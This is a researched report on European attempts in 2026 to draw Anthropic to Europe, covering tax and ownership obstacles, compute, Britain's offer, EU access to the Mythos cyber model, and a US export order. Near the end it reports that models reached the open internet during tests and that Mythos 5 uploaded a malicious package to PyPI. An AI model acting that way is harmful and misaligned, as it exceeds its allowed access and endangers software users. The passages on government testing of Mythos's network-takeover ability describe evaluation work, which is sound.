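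European governments have mostly dealt with military AI through policy. According to Goutbeek, they have sought international commitments to keep humans in control of lethal autonomous systems, which work only if adversaries can be trusted to follow them too. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Ball that Europe does not necessarily have robust rules for defence. She expected governments to respond to the dispute by pressing for such rules, buying largely American models for their own forces, or both.

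Some of those governments might also have agreed with Hegseth. Marc De Vos of the Brussels think tank Itinera told Ball that the clear lesson for any government outside the United States was "You have to control your own technology." A defence minister who believes that will not be keen to give a supplier a veto, and the committee in the manifesto would have had a binding veto. Mieves's guarantee of partnership, as DW summarised it, did not settle whether European armed forces would accept the two restrictions in their own contracts.

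The AI Act gave Anthropic's leaders no reason to accept an offer to move, because the company already had to comply with it from San Francisco. Similar values might still have made them more willing to listen.

### Mieves's defence and the response

Mieves told DW that the proposal was "very difficult" and that "the probability that it will really work is low". He wanted it to sound radical. He said politicians "waffle on" about digital sovereignty but never make a concrete plan, and that Europe had to "think much bigger" if it did not want to leave AI to the United States and China. He hoped to force a discussion about what to do.

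An open letter is a poor way to recruit a company in Anthropic's position, though it is a sensible way to start a discussion. Leicht had already asked his European friends to avoid "big public statements, open letters, policymaker communications" about the idea. He argued that Anthropic could not leave and that the Trump administration knew it, so an offer would give the company no bargaining power. If the idea attracted attention, Anthropic would have to reject it publicly to avoid further retaliation, and its opponents could call the company disloyal.

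The White House's answer to Khan supports this a little. When the BBC asked about the mayor's letter, a spokesperson repeated Trump's line about a "radical left, woke company", according to MyJoyOnline. The White House had been saying this before Khan wrote, and it announced no new measure against Anthropic. A private approach would have been safer for the company, but it would have done nothing for the public debate that Mieves wanted.

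Anthropic did not respond to DW's repeated requests for comment before the article appeared. Neither Merz's office, the Commission nor the SPD leadership appears to have answered the letter publicly. Anthropic had good reason to keep quiet because it was in court trying to restore its position in Washington, though it may just have missed DW's deadline. Merz and von der Leyen had little to gain by endorsing a plan that its own sponsor thought unlikely to succeed.

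In a commentary for the website Treffpunkteuropa, written no earlier than April, Oisín Cahalane complained that Europe "should have offered" Amodei a base across the Atlantic. He did not mention that a member of the Bundestag had proposed this in March. By May, Mieves had turned to the shortage of money for AI, and he and Schätzl were calling for one trillion euros of private capital, osna.fm reported.

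## What a move to Europe would have required

Mieves asked for a "base" without specifying what should move. Supporters could have meant transferring the company's legal seat to a European country, moving its researchers, training and running Claude on European compute, or opening a laboratory and perhaps listing shares while the company stayed American. Opening a laboratory would have required a building, some work visas and a budget. Transferring the legal seat would have required restructuring one of the world's most valuable companies, and would still have left most of its staff, computers and customers in the United States.

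### Abbou's objections

Daniel Abbou, the head of the German AI association BVKI, told DW that Mieves had a "very, very nice idea" and that he would be extremely happy to see Anthropic in Europe, but he thought the plan unrealistic. Anthropic's main investors were American, and the company depended on American cloud services and capital markets. Abbou feared that a move could "massively endanger the contracts and liquidity of Anthropic". He also doubted that the company was about to lose its American business. He said that Claude Code and Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest top model, were "going through the roof".

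In March Abbou had little information beyond press reports and the company's own announcements. Much better figures appeared on 26 October, when Anthropic filed its S-1, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Amendments and a final prospectus followed in November. By then Anthropic was much larger than the company Mieves had written about, and probably harder to move.

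Abbou was right about demand, and the lost Pentagon agreement was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz still thought the third quarter's growth was weak by the company's standards.

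An offer from Berlin had to compete with a home market that supplied about two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. About a third came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short report on a Chinese financial site. Malay Mail (2025) reported that in September 2025 Anthropic put the share of consumer usage outside the United States at nearly 80 percent. The share of usage abroad could be much higher than the share of revenue because consumers often use Claude for free or on a cheap subscription, and subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of revenue. Neither figure shows Europe separately, but Europe's share of revenue cannot have been more than a third.

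### Moving the legal seat

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Such a company usually moves abroad by setting up a new parent company, for example in Germany, and having shareholders exchange their old shares for shares in the new parent. The American corporation then continues as a subsidiary with the same employees and contracts.

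Delaware law generally requires the board and a majority of shareholder votes to approve a merger of this kind. Amazon and Google could not have voted it down. At the November share offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, all of it non-voting stock, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the majority of the board. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their backgrounds include AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to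 make directors answerable to someone other than shareholders. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

The founders' special share did not yet exist in March, because Anthropic created it for the share offering. Even so, the structure weakens Abbou's point about investors. A European government that wanted to move the legal seat would have needed to persuade the founders and the directors chosen by the trust, and Mieves had not written to either group.

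Amazon and Google could also have made a move difficult in other ways. Besides renting computers to Anthropic, they and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 the share was 44 percent. All three companies also sell their own AI models, and Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might put their own need for compute first. The three companies would have had no obvious reason to punish Anthropic just for changing its legal seat. But if the move had caused a new dispute with the US government, they would have had to weigh their government contracts against their business with Anthropic, a choice Hegseth's post had already threatened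 to force on them.

A German parent company would have been subject to German company law, and its directors could have met in Munich, beyond the direct reach of an American court. But the American subsidiary would still have had to obey the US government, and US export rules can apply to technology developed in America regardless of who owns it. The supply chain risk designation would not have lapsed, since the Pentagon can exclude suppliers of any nationality. The US government also restricts security clearances for foreign-owned companies, so the move would have endangered the clearances Anthropic still held.

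### The US tax rule on moving abroad

Congress added section 7874 to the tax code in 2004, after several American companies had moved their legal seats to places such as Bermuda to save tax while their managers stayed at home. What matters is how much of the new foreign parent the old shareholders own in return for their old shares:

| Old shareholders' part of the new parent | Treatment under section 7874 |
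|---|---|
| 80 percent or more | The United States taxes the parent as an American company |
| 60 to just under 80 percent | The parent counts as foreign, but the group loses certain tax advantages, some of them for ten years |
| Under 60 percent | The rule does not apply |

If Anthropic had merged with Mistral under a new German parent at its February valuation of $380 billion, the United States would have gone on taxing the parent as an American company. Mistral was valued at €11.7 billion, or about $13.6 billion at the exchange rate DW used in March, so Anthropic's shareholders would have received 96.5 percent of the combined $393.6 billion company. Only Europe's largest companies are worth enough to have changed that. Anthropic would have needed a partner worth more than $95 billion to bring its shareholders' stake below 80 percent, and one worth more than $253 billion to bring it below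 60 percent.

Mieves's alliance of investors could not have solved this by putting in cash. The tax authorities generally do not count shares that the new parent issues for cash as part of such a deal, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by diluting their old shareholders.

An exception applies to companies that already do substantial business in the new parent's country, meaning that at least a quarter of the group's employees, payroll, assets and income are there. The test applies to a single country, so the Paris office would not have helped a German parent qualify. Income was the clearest obstacle, because only a third of Anthropic's revenue came from outside the US, and Germany would have had to supply three-quarters of that third.

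Avoiding section 7874 might have been expensive too. When American shareholders exchange their shares for more than half of a foreign company, they generally owe tax on their gains immediately, even though they receive no cash. Lichtenberg puts the combined paper gain of Amazon and Google at roughly $260 billion at the November offering price. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the two would owe about $55 billion, which would give them a good reason to oppose a move even without a vote.

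None of this prohibits a move. A company might accept American taxes to escape political pressure, but it would owe them on top of German taxes, less any credits, so a German offer of lower corporate tax would have lost much of its appeal.

### Moving the researchers

The knowledge of the people who design and train Claude may have been more valuable to Europe than the company's registered address. Anthropic was already hiring abroad, and Malay Mail reported in September 2025 that it planned to triple its international workforce that year and expand its applied AI team fivefold. The company was responding to foreign demand for Claude, and the Munich and Paris offices that followed were mainly for sales and partnerships, so moving a core research team would have been a different decision.

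Germany could have made it easier for staff to move by processing visas quickly, helping families find schools and reducing the tax on employees' shares, which its start-ups have long complained about. But many researchers would have had to leave San Francisco, where other leading laboratories compete to hire them, and some might have changed employers rather than move.

A team in Munich would also have kept using computers in America. It could have started training runs from Germany, but the finished models would have been stored in American data centres, and Washington could still have cut off the team's access. The June export order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, including the company's own foreign staff, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). A German researcher could therefore have lost access to a model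 they had helped build.

Skills are harder to withdraw. When Mistral's founders left Google DeepMind and Meta, their American employers kept the models and patents, but the founders stayed in France and within two and a half years had built a European competitor worth nearly €12 billion. This is probably the best argument for attracting researchers even if their employer remains American.

### Training and running Claude on European compute

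Running a model for customers in Europe is the easier part. Amazon already offered Claude from data centres in Frankfurt and other European cities, which kept customers' data in the region and reduced delays. But Amazon operates those centres and must obey American law.

*KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* ("AI data centres in Germany"), a report available from the German digital ministry, sets two conditions for sovereign compute (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025). The data centre must be in Germany or the EU, and a German or other European company must operate it. An Amazon centre in Frankfurt fails the second condition. The definition allows foreign chips because Fox and colleagues consider an all-European supply of AI chips unrealistic for the next few years. They argue that chips already installed in a European company's own building are much harder for a foreign government to take away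 than rented capacity.

Europe had little such capacity. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, estimated in June that Europe controlled less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The report's figure for Germany, less than 2 percent of global AI compute, is consistent with his estimate, but the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's supercomputer capacity. Germany's largest AI machine, Jupiter in Jülich, had computing power equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000.

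Fox and colleagues also estimated that by the end of 2028, Germany would need computing power equal to 3.4 million H100 chips and 3.4 gigawatts of electrical capacity to use AI throughout its economy and public administration. If it also wanted to train its own leading models, it would need the equivalent of 6 million H100s and 5.9 gigawatts. The additional power, about 2.5 gigawatts, is more than two large nuclear reactors produce.

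The EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres built with public support, would have covered only part of this. The original plan was for about 100,000 chips in each, or 700,000 across seven. Newer chips are more powerful, but if each equalled two and a half H100s, the seven would provide the equivalent of 1.75 million H100s, well short of 2.6 million. They would also have other customers. Fox and colleagues expected the first to open in 2027, and only if the tender, permits and grid connection went smoothly.

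Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. According to the prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, it must pay "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly over those periods, the payments to the two American suppliers come to about $27 billion a year while both contracts run, or some €24 billion at the March exchange rate. By comparison, von der Leyen in November put the total cost of seven gigafactories at about €30 billion.

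Estimates of the total vary with what they include. Rijo counts at least $269 billion for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion for all compute commitments and expects Anthropic to need still more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, on the advisory firm blog capefearadvisors, lists among the company's deals a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. That single site would have half the capacity that Fox and colleagues recommend for their least ambitious strategy for Germany, in which the country uses AI only in some areas.

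These contracts support Abbou's objection about cloud services more strongly than anything he could have cited in March. If Anthropic had moved its training to European operators, it would have had to pay them while still paying Google and Amazon. It would also have had to adapt its software, because it trains partly on chips that Google and Amazon design, and Amazon offers its chips mainly through its own cloud.

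A partial move was more plausible. Fluidstack, the cloud company with which Anthropic had announced $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025, was planning a one-gigawatt campus in France for 2028. Fox and colleagues estimated its computing power as equivalent to nearly 1.3 million H100 chips, far more than Jupiter or any single gigafactory. As Anthropic needed more compute, it could have placed some of its new orders there without breaking its existing contracts. Whether that capacity would have counted as sovereign depends on who owned and operated the site.

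### A joint laboratory or a share listing

Abbou thought Europe should set up an "AI lab" with Anthropic. He called it a "reverse brain-drain initiative" that would give European researchers a reason not to leave for American companies. Anthropic could have agreed to this without relocating, asking Amazon for permission or breaking a contract, and it would have been much less politically provocative than publicly leaving America.

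DW does not report who would have paid for the laboratory or owned its results, and its value to Europe would have depended on both. If Anthropic owned everything, the laboratory would have been another foreign branch, like Google DeepMind in London, where British researchers do leading work for an American parent. If a public institute shared the rights and could publish the results, European companies could have built on them whatever the US government decided. Anthropic would hardly have shared its most valuable training methods on those terms, but it might have shared research on safety or on how models work internally.

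Germany had possible partners. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reported in June that the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the French institute Inria were about to sign an agreement for a joint AI centre, which would open offices in both countries from July and start work by the end of the year. A joint laboratory with Anthropic could have been attached to this centre, but the researchers would still have needed a great deal of compute, most likely from an American supplier.

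Listing shares in Europe would have changed less. With a dual listing, Anthropic could have sold shares in Frankfurt as well as New York, which might have attracted European savers and funds that prefer to invest in euros. It chose the American exchange Nasdaq. European funds can buy shares there too, and German exchanges routinely trade American shares without the company's involvement. A Frankfurt listing would have brought some European disclosure duties, but no control over the models and no protection from an American order.

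### The price of a 10 percent stake

In March, Mieves's alliance of European investors would have needed about €33 billion to buy a tenth of Anthropic, slightly more than the planned cost of all seven gigafactories. The price then rose faster than parliaments could have approved the money. Anthropic raised new capital in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In November it set its offering price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and Fortune put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

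Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek. If $83 a share values the company at $1.5 trillion, $106.45 values it at about $1.9 trillion.

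| Date (2026) | Valuation | Cost of 10 percent | In euros, at the March exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $38 billion | €33 billion |
| May | $965 billion | $97 billion | €83 billion |
| 18 November | $1.5 trillion | $150 billion | €129 billion |
| 30 November | $1.9 trillion | $192 billion | €166 billion |

The November figures may overstate the cost. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion at the offering price. The $1.5 trillion figure presumably also includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for employees and holders of convertible notes. If only issued shares are counted, a tenth of the company would have cost about $110 billion on 18 November and $142 billion on 30 November. The later price is still about four times the gigafactory budget. A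 tenth would also have been 1.33 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion that Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold in the offering.

If an alliance had bought a stake in March, it would have been worth two and a half times the purchase price at the May valuation, before allowing for dilution by new shares. Pension funds might have regretted missing that return, but no one could have promised it in March, and it would not by itself have given Europe sovereignty.

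A 10 percent stake in ordinary voting shares would have given a European alliance little influence. Amazon and Google together hold 28 percent of the company without votes, so the alliance would have owned about 14 percent of the remaining shares. All the ordinary shares together carry just under half the votes, so the alliance would have had about 7 percent of the votes and no say over the directors whom the trust elects. The US government could also have intervened. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments under the Treasury, can review even some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, and the president can block a deal.

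Anthropic had little need for European money. It had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Abbou's worry about its liquidity made more sense in March, when the company had just raised $30 billion and expected to lose billions in sales if every US measure stood. Anthropic solved that problem within months by raising money in American capital markets. Lichtenberg names seven buyers in a further $26 billion private sale alongside the November offering: six American companies and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

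German start-ups need the money much more. Abbou told DW that Europe mainly lacked opportunities for companies to grow large enough to attract venture capital. He said paying for expansion was the biggest problem for the 600 AI companies in his association, and the reason so many of them went to the United States. He speaks for companies that would benefit from such funding, but other evidence supports his view. Kaufmann reports that the DFKI listed "significantly more investment capital" first among Europe's needs, followed by data centres, energy and chips. Mistral, the most successful European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, while Anthropic's February round was about 15 times as large.

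The €33 billion for a tenth of Anthropic would have come to €55 million for each of Abbou's 600 companies. An equal split would not have been sensible, and most of those companies will never train a frontier model. But with even part of the money, the same investors could have bought large stakes with real voting rights in the strongest 20 or 30, which were already headquartered in Germany.

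## The British offer, the Mythos model and the SPD's investment plan, April and May 2026

While Mieves waited for a public answer from Merz and von der Leyen, British civil servants were preparing a more modest offer. In early April the *Financial Times* reported that staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had drafted proposals for Anthropic, with support from the prime minister's office. The ideas ranged from a bigger London office to a dual stock listing in Britain and the United States, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Officials planned to put them to Amodei in late May, when he was due to meet European customers and policymakers.

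### A larger office and a second listing

People familiar with the plans told the *Financial Times* that the government had stepped up its efforts after the Pentagon's designation. Publicly, the business secretary, Peter Kyle, said only that he hoped Anthropic and many other growing firms would invest more in Britain, according to *City AM*.

Britain started from a stronger position than Germany. Anthropic had about 200 employees there, and Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, had been a senior adviser to the company since 2025. About 60 of the London staff were AI researchers, whereas the Munich and Paris offices were mainly commercial, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* pointed out that London also had Google DeepMind and that OpenAI had promised in February to expand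 there. Anthropic would have to compete with both for staff, but it could also hire their London employees without asking them to move abroad.

The British request was much smaller than Mieves's. A larger office and a second listing would have left Anthropic's legal seat, leadership and most of its computers in the United States, and the reported plans included no European investors' alliance. Britain would have gained jobs, research and a large technology company for a stock exchange that has few, but an American order to cut off foreign users would still have applied to it.

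British officials knew that they lacked a domestic competitor to the leading American laboratories, and persuading an American company to grow in London was far cheaper than building one. In March the government had announced a state-backed AI research lab with £40 million, equal to a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue at its February run rate.

### What came of the offer

Soon afterwards, in mid-April, Anthropic announced that it would take 158,000 square feet of office space at Regent's Place in central London, with room for about 800 people. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* reports that Pip White, who runs the company's business in the northern part of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, praised Britain's "exceptional pool of AI talent" and its understanding of AI safety. The company also cited demand from European businesses.

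The government's drafts probably had little to do with the expansion. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* notes that it followed the officials' push, but companies rarely find and lease a building of that size in a few weeks, and Amodei had not yet made the visit at which he was to hear the proposals. The political attention may have helped with a decision that Anthropic was already close to making. Having an office with 800 seats also does not commit the company to filling them.

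Amodei came to Britain in May, but only for a day or two. Anthropic had invited about 50 heads of large European companies to a country house in Oxfordshire, with Sunak among the guests, and Amodei was supposed to travel on to another part of Europe. According to Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, he cut the trip short because of the demands of the company's new model, Mythos. One person familiar with the plans had called a London listing "the dream", but in November Anthropic chose Nasdaq alone.

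### What Mythos could do

Anthropic had announced a version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that uses them to break in. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, by early June the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser.

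The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of experiment. The first used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

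These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to go from exploring the network to controlling it completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos was clearly better, but the averages suggest a smaller improvement than the first complete takeover does.

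The test was also easier than a real attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending that network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones. The finding was still worrying because many small firms and town halls have weak defences.

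Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence of whether it could attack a factory or power station. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

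### Why Anthropic limited access

Mythos can find software flaws, which helps criminals as well as defenders. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have used it to exploit flaws before software makers repaired them. The company instead gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* describes a coalition of more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which could use the model only for defence. They were to secure critical software before other developers released models with similar abilities.

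Most of the first users were American. They included government agencies and several banks, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, and Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model. Europeans benefited indirectly, because a fix to Windows or Linux reaches users everywhere. But Project Glasswing's participants were unlikely to check software that a German ministry or a French power company had written for its own use.

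Mythos changed what Europeans wanted from Anthropic. In March, the company's European admirers had discussed its principles and where it might put its headquarters. By May, the pressing question was whether European authorities could use, or even examine, a model that American companies already had. Setting up a European headquarters would have been a slow way to get that access, while an access agreement could in theory be ready in weeks.

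Daniel Abbou's association of German AI companies is an example of this shift. Two months after Abbou told DW that he would be delighted to see Anthropic in Europe, he and three colleagues signed a letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026) ("European AI cyber sovereignty"), that treated Mythos as an immediate security matter. They cited the British result of 3 attempts in 10 and complained that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable picture of their abilities. This was true of the EU, but the British government, which had produced the result they cited, did have access.

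The association called dependence on non-European countries for security-critical models strategically unacceptable. It wanted Germany and Europe to develop their own AI for detecting and repelling attacks. It also asked for a national task force of experts from companies, universities and the security authorities, which could have started work before Europe had a model comparable to Mythos. It sought public money for red-teaming, in which researchers attack AI models to find their weaknesses, and its own members would have been obvious candidates for some of that money.

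### The Commission's talks with Anthropic

On 17 April the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission was talking to Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. The Commission had little legal leverage at that point. Its powers to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models would begin only on 2 August, and the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. Regnier relied on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic had agreed to follow. Landauro reports in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* that he read the code as requiring the company to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

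Also on 17 April, Amodei met officials at the White House, which wanted wider access to Mythos and called the conversation "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Mieves had counted on a lasting break between the company and Washington, but Mythos gave them both a reason to talk.

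Members of the European Parliament were growing impatient by May. Thirty of them, from six political groups, wrote to Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, warning that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools. They wanted access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission to offer OpenAI's new model and said the company was also contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

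Commission officials then went to San Francisco. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that they wanted to know more about what Mythos could do and would ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. This would make ENISA the first EU body with access to Mythos.

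Before the EU could use the model, it had to set up a secure way of doing so, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the two sides had to agree on terms. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks who said that agreeing on "an appropriate framework" was now the priority. One difficulty, according to the *Financial Times* report that Heise cites, was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used Mythos on them. This was a reasonable concern, because an agency that uses a model to search its network for flaws may show the model's owner where the network is weakest.

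### ENISA gets Mythos in September

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that Anthropic's selected partners had received this version three months earlier. The June export order, which barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, probably contributed to the delay.

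The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* compares Anthropic unfavourably with OpenAI. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but waited five months for Mythos after it was first announced. Since August the Commission had been able to demand access to models under the AI Act, and it had said it would do so if necessary. The Commission did not say whether this threat had influenced Anthropic. The company had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, so it evidently agreed in principle without needing to be compelled, but the powers may have helped to finish the negotiations.

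Even then, ENISA did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already produced, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The three-month delay mattered because the British tests in the spring had shown how much a single month of development could change. The Next Web adds that neither side had said exactly which configuration ENISA was testing. Different safeguards can produce different results, and a tester whose requests are refused may learn more about the safeguards than about the underlying model.

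The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Studying two such models at once was a lot of work for ENISA, a small agency.

Britain's privileged access proved less secure than it had looked in April. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing, and that people in Britain feared Washington alone would review the most advanced models in future. Anthropic had hundreds of employees in London and was about to have room for many more, but this did not oblige it to give the British government access, so a base in Munich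 may not guarantee German access either.

### One trillion euros of private capital

Mieves had meanwhile changed his approach. In May he and Schätzl, the parliamentary group's digital policy spokesperson, published a strategy paper that called for one trillion euros of private capital for European AI. They argued that public money alone could not pay for the investment Europe needed to compete with the United States and China, so the state should steer private money into strategic infrastructure and leave most of the financing to others, according to osna.fm.

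In his March letter, Mieves had praised Anthropic's human-centred AI. In the paper, he and Schätzl cited the company's models as an example of systems that could make dangerous cyberattacks easier, and described compute as a matter of national security. They argued that whoever had strong models and infrastructure could react fastest and close gaps in critical systems. The two positions are compatible, since a company can have good principles and still build something dangerous. But the paper's argument gives Europe a reason to have its own models and compute even if Anthropic is entirely trustworthy.

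Most of the money was to come from institutions such as pension funds and insurance companies, and would go into AI data centres, start-ups, growing companies and European technology providers. Mieves had already wanted pension funds in his alliance of investors, but under the March proposal they would have bought a minority stake in Anthropic, with its owners' consent. Under the new plan they would finance European companies and data centres, which did not require Anthropic's agreement.

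The main instrument was a procurement guarantee, a promise by the state to buy a certain amount of AI compute. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre for €4 billion, about the average cost of one of the EU's planned gigafactories. A pension fund will hesitate to lend the money if it does not know who will rent the machines. If the German government signs a ten-year contract to use some of them, the fund can count on that income, and the company can borrow more cheaply. American data centres rely on a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic's long-term commitments to Google and Amazon take the place of the government contract.

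A guarantee costs the state little at first, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, and a government that has promised to rent them for ten may end up paying for machines it no longer wants. Schätzl and Mieves saw an advantage over ordinary subsidies because the state could set requirements for security, data protection, energy efficiency, prices, location and working conditions, and buy only from operators that met them.

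The sum is harder to defend. A trillion euros was more than Anthropic's entire May valuation, about €830 billion at the March exchange rate. Spread over ten years, it would have come to €100 billion a year, more than three times the cost of the seven gigafactories. Three SPD members of parliament had recently proposed letting pension funds invest up to 5 percent of their money in start-ups, along with tax credits for research and easier rules for insurers. According to osna.fm's *SPDs New Pension Fund Plan to Invest Up to 5% in Start‑ups*, they expected these measures to help the WIN Initiative, a German programme to raise capital for young companies, grow to €25 billion by 2030, a fortieth of a trillion.

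Europe has the savings, since insurers and pension funds in the EU manage somewhat more than €10 trillion, but a trillion would be up to a tenth of everything they hold. Even if all of them had invested 5 percent, and put all of it into AI, they would have reached only a little over half the target. Most of them hold large amounts of bonds because they have to pay pensions and claims on time, and EU rules require insurers to set aside more of their own capital for risky shares. Relaxing those rules would free some money. It would also expose people's pensions to an industry in which investments can lose all their value, and the managers would still have to find enough good European companies to buy.

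Schätzl's name gave the paper more political weight than the March letter had, but the two men still could not commit the government to it. Merz's ministers would have had to sign the procurement guarantees, and changes to the rules for insurers would have needed agreement in Brussels. Fox and colleagues expected the first gigafactory in 2027 at the earliest, so the plan could not have given a German authority anything like Mythos in 2026.

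New data centres would not necessarily have made Europe independent either. The conditions that osna.fm lists include a data centre's location but not its operator's nationality, so Amazon's centre in Frankfurt could qualify. Even a European operator might run mostly American models, because its customers would want the best ones. Replacing Claude would have required spending some of the trillion on years of training runs at a company such as Mistral, with no certainty that it would catch up.

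## The US export order of June 2026 and Austria's proposal to host Anthropic

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. By Friday night the company had switched off both because of an order from the US Commerce Department. European customers, who had lost nothing from the exclusion in March, now lost a product they had already begun to use.

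### The order of 12 June

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The term covers people who are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, wherever they live, and organisations incorporated outside the United States. It therefore included Anthropic's foreign employees, even those in San Francisco.

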